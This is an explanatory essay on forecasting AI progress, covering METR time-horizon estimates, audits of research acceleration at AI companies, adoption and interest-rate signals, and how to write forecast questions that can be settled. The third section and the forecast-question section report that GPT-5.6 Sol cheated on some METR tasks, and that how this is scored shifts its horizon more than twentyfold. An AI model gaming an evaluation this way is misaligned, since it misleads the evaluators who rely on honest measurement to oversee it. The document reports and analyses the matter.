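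*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that a model completes half the time. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the longest horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. The difference matters to a forecast because horizons grow 3.3-fold in a year if they double every seven months, and eightfold if they double every four.

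New models have become too capable for the test to measure well. The tasks behind the original measurements mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the prediction much too conservative.

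METR reported in June 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated on some tasks, so its time horizon depended on how one scored those attempts. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives about 11 hours if they count as failures, 71 hours if they are left out, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Only five of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more.

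*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), METR's November 2026 update, added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that progress on tasks a computer can check remained exponential, but models did worse when they had to use judgment. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to investigate next is a large part of research, so results on these tasks are more relevant to research automation than another doubling on coding problems.

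Increasing task length by the same multiple does not always increase difficulty by the same amount. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyzed results from 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early fast growth in time horizons came from AI systems passing through this range.

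Benchmark horizons may also be far longer than those for real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared data on internal AI use at OpenAI and Google with horizons inferred from ECI scores. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months of progress at one doubling every four months. If the factor stayed constant, a forecaster who relied on benchmarks would expect each level of real performance about 20 months too early. Naam finds that the gap is growing, which would make the error larger. But some of the gap may come from errors in converting ECI scores into horizons.

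### How fast AI research is moving

The most direct evidence on research automation comes from inside AI companies. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, examining unpublished data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing, and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that, at least on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

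METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast rests largely on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

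METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. As Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, explains, METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain it, but thought that factors other than AI had probably mattered more in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, measured in logarithms, its contribution is

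$$2^{0.8} \approx 1.7$$

so AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues use the same figure, which they calculate is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress published in 2025. Before METR's report, Kokotajlo was the most bullish of the group, with a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Afterward, all of them expected one in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress down.

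That is a big change to base on one company, one index and a guess about causes. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. But METR had little to gain from a dramatic result, since it took no payment from Anthropic. Its team also had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Mowshowitz had expected one and so changed forecasts only slightly.

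Weaker evidence about research speed is easy to come by. Companies report how much code AI writes, but code is only part of research. If coding takes up a share $c$ of the work and becomes $k$ times as fast, research speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-c) + c/k}$$

When coding is half of the work, making it eight times as fast speeds up research by a factor of only 1.8, and even instant coding could only double the pace. Kwa, a METR researcher, argued in July 2026 that the amount of code a team produces also overstates the gain, because easier coding lets the team try more ideas, including many that it would not previously have thought worth the trouble.

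Staff surveys can be weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) found that a survey cited in one of Anthropic's risk reports provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and the kind of question it asked rarely gets well-calibrated answers. Announcements are even weaker evidence. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, Latent Space reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called it the automated AI research intern he had wanted. An executive might well describe a flagship product this way whether full automation was one year away or ten.

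Google DeepMind's evidence conflicts with METR's. In October 2026 the company reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The company attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organizational investment.

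A month later, in an interview published on November 29, Google DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different account. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. AI could be doing much of that work without speeding up progress beyond its old trend, so the two accounts don't strictly contradict each other. The October report deserves more weight because it compares the pace of progress with an earlier pace.

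In the illustrative example, a report of a doubling at one laboratory raised the forecast from 20% to 50%. A report of no speed-up at another leading laboratory would lower it to 33% if such a report is half as likely when the milestone is near as when it is not. The forecast stays well above 20% because it takes only one company to automate research.

### When laboratories hold back their best models

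Surveys, revenue and chat logs cover only models that customers can use. Anthropic offered Claude Fable 5.2 to all paying subscribers in November 2026, but limited Mythos, a version without the same safeguards, to vetted groups (Linford (2026), in *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust*). Axios reported the same month that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones.

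Outside testers have the same problem. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* notes that nobody could independently evaluate Claude Mythos 5 because Anthropic did not release it to the public. Safeguards can also lower public models' scores. When the testing firm Artificial Analysis evaluated Claude Fable 5, the system sent about 8% of the tasks to a weaker model.

If a company keeps each model to itself for six months and the ECI frontier rises by 14 points a year, public models are about seven points behind the company's internal ones. If the rate of progress doubles and the delay stays the same, the gap grows to 14 points. If the company stopped releasing models, adoption and consumer surplus might level off just as its internal research was speeding up. A later release would then look like a sudden leap, even though the work was done months earlier.

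Mowshowitz explains that with METR's data on public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic had made a single jump and then returned to its old pace. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made that interpretation hard to defend. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research in July.

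### Does slow diffusion mean long timelines?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI's effects depend on how quickly people and institutions change. After researchers invent a method, companies have to turn it into products, workers have to learn to use those products, and organizations have to rearrange their work around them. Each step has its own speed limit, which is lower where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades, even if the methods improve quickly.

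Chatbots have spread much faster than older technologies. Electricity took around 40 years to reach 70% of US households. Epoch AI extrapolated from such technologies and estimated that a product launched in 2022 would take about eight years to reach 10% of Americans and 10.5 years to reach 30%. ChatGPT reached 10% in just under two years and 30% about six months later, counting only people who used it every week. But anyone with a phone could start using ChatGPT in a minute, whereas a hospital needs years to redesign its work. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that many people who use AI use it only occasionally.

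Forecasters such as Lifland and colleagues expect AI companies to automate their own research first. An AI company can use a new model the day training ends, without persuading customers or retraining a large workforce. It also has more computing power to run the model than almost anyone else. On this view, slow adoption by dentists and law firms is very weak evidence about when AI companies will automate their research.

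Both sides could be right about the dates they care about most, since AI might automate research in 2028 and still take until 2045 to do most paid work. They disagree about what would happen between those dates. Automated researchers might invent systems so capable that companies barely needed to reorganize around them, or they might be held up by experiments, chip factories and questions that need judgment. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that the failures on open-ended tasks in METR's update were no surprise. If METR's staff began to find AI-designed tests useful, that would count against this skepticism more than another hundred million chatbot users would.

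### What interest rates reveal about investors' expectations

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish, in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* (2023), look at what investors expect. People who think they will be much richer in 20 years have less reason to save now. The same is true of people who think humanity may not survive that long. In both cases, lenders demand a higher real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation. A simple version of the theory is

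$$r = \rho + \gamma g + \delta$$

where $r$ is the real interest rate, $\rho$ is people's impatience, $g$ is the expected growth of consumption, $\gamma$ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal, and $\delta$ is the yearly risk of extinction. With $\rho$ at 1%, $\gamma$ at 1, growth of 2% and no risk of extinction, the rate is 3%. Expected growth of 10% would raise it to 11%. A 5% yearly risk of extinction, with growth still at 2%, would raise it to 8%. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded from the low long-term rates of the time that markets did not expect transformative AI soon.

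Investors may be wrong. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish reply that anyone who knew better could make money by betting on higher rates, but the bet pays off only if other investors change their minds while the money is still useful. The formula also assumes that everyone shares in average growth. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs while making other people rich have good reason to save more, which pushes rates down.

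Bond market reactions to AI news fit poorly with simple versions of the theory. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), studied major model releases in 2023 and 2024 and found that long-term yields typically fell afterward and stayed lower for weeks. In the standard model, this means that investors came to expect slower growth or saw less chance of extreme outcomes, good or bad.

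Rising real interest rates are also ambiguous. Their "mild" rating in Stanford's tracker could reflect expectations of rapid growth, but government deficits or heavy borrowing to build data centers could also raise them. A large, lasting rise in long-term rates across many countries would be better evidence. Such a rise would mainly inform forecasts of economic transformation, because a company could automate its research years before most people became richer.

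Unmeasured gains from free AI have a small effect even here. Inflation-linked bonds compensate investors for official inflation, so if new-goods bias makes official inflation 0.2 percentage points too high, the true real return is 0.2 points higher than the quoted one. That error is small compared with the increases of several points in the examples above.

### A table of signals

Displacement distorts most of the economic statistics in this table but has little direct effect on tests of the models themselves.

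| Signal | What it measures | Bias from displacement | Forecast it informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption surveys | Share of people or firms using AI | Down, if built-in AI replaces a chatbot and users don't notice it | Economy |
| Consumer surplus | What users would lose without AI | Up, if older alternatives close | Economy, weakly |
| Time diaries and browsing data | How people spend their time | Down, if AI finishes tasks faster | Economy, weakly |
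| Visits to other websites | Activities that chatbots replace | Falls as AI use grows | Tasks, weakly |
| GDP | Recorded output | Down, if households replace purchases with free AI | Economy |
| Productivity | Recorded output per paid hour | Either way for households; usually up when firms replace services | Economy |
| AI revenue | Payments for AI | Down, if free or bundled AI replaces paid AI | Research, through funding; tasks, if customers renew |
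| Token volume | Text that models process | Up, if AI answers replace ordinary search results | Economy; demand for computing |
| Investment | Resources and expected demand | Little | Research |
| Capability indexes | Performance on tests | None | Tasks |
| Time horizons | Length of tasks that AI can finish | None | Tasks and research |
| Audits of research speed | Pace of progress inside a company | None | Research |
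| Long-term real interest rates | Investors' expectations | Slightly down | Economy |

### Writing forecast questions that can be settled

A forecasting question such as "Will most US companies use AI by 2028?" has no clear answer, even with perfect data. Its author should name the survey that will be used to answer it and quote the survey's exact wording. That wording may change, as it did in the Census survey in late 2025, so the author could say in advance whether to use the last result under the old wording or cancel the forecasting question.

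Forecasters should also state whether they weight adoption by firm or by employment. A forecast that at least 30% of firms would use AI by October 2026 was wrong under the firm-weighted Census rate of 23% but right under the employment-weighted rate of 34%.

Questions about AI use need a measure of intensity as well as adoption. Allen reports that in November 2025, 41% of US workers used generative AI for their job but only 12% had used it daily in the previous week. Asking how many workers use AI daily, or for how many hours, makes it easier to distinguish a change in habits from a few more people trying a chatbot. A suitable question might be: "In the last Real-Time Population Survey of 2027, will at least 25% of US workers report daily use of generative AI for their job in the previous week?"

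Question writers should specify which version of a capability index they are using. Claude Fable 5.1 had 164 points in Lee's article but 166 in the October newsletter, a difference large enough to change the answer to a close question. One solution is to ask about the difference between two models' scores on the same day. For questions about time horizons, writers should specify the success rate, whether unreleased models count, and how to count cheating. The treatment of cheating changed the result for GPT-5.6 Sol by a factor of more than 20.

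Forecasting questions about research speed should specify a baseline and which companies' models count. One could ask, "Will METR report by the end of 2027 that Anthropic's models improved at least three times as fast over the previous 12 months as between March 2024 and October 2025?" The question should state that only Anthropic's models count, since including other companies' models lowered METR's estimate from 1.9 to 1.4. It should also include a separate outcome for "no report", because a company's refusal to give access next time would not show that its research had slowed down.
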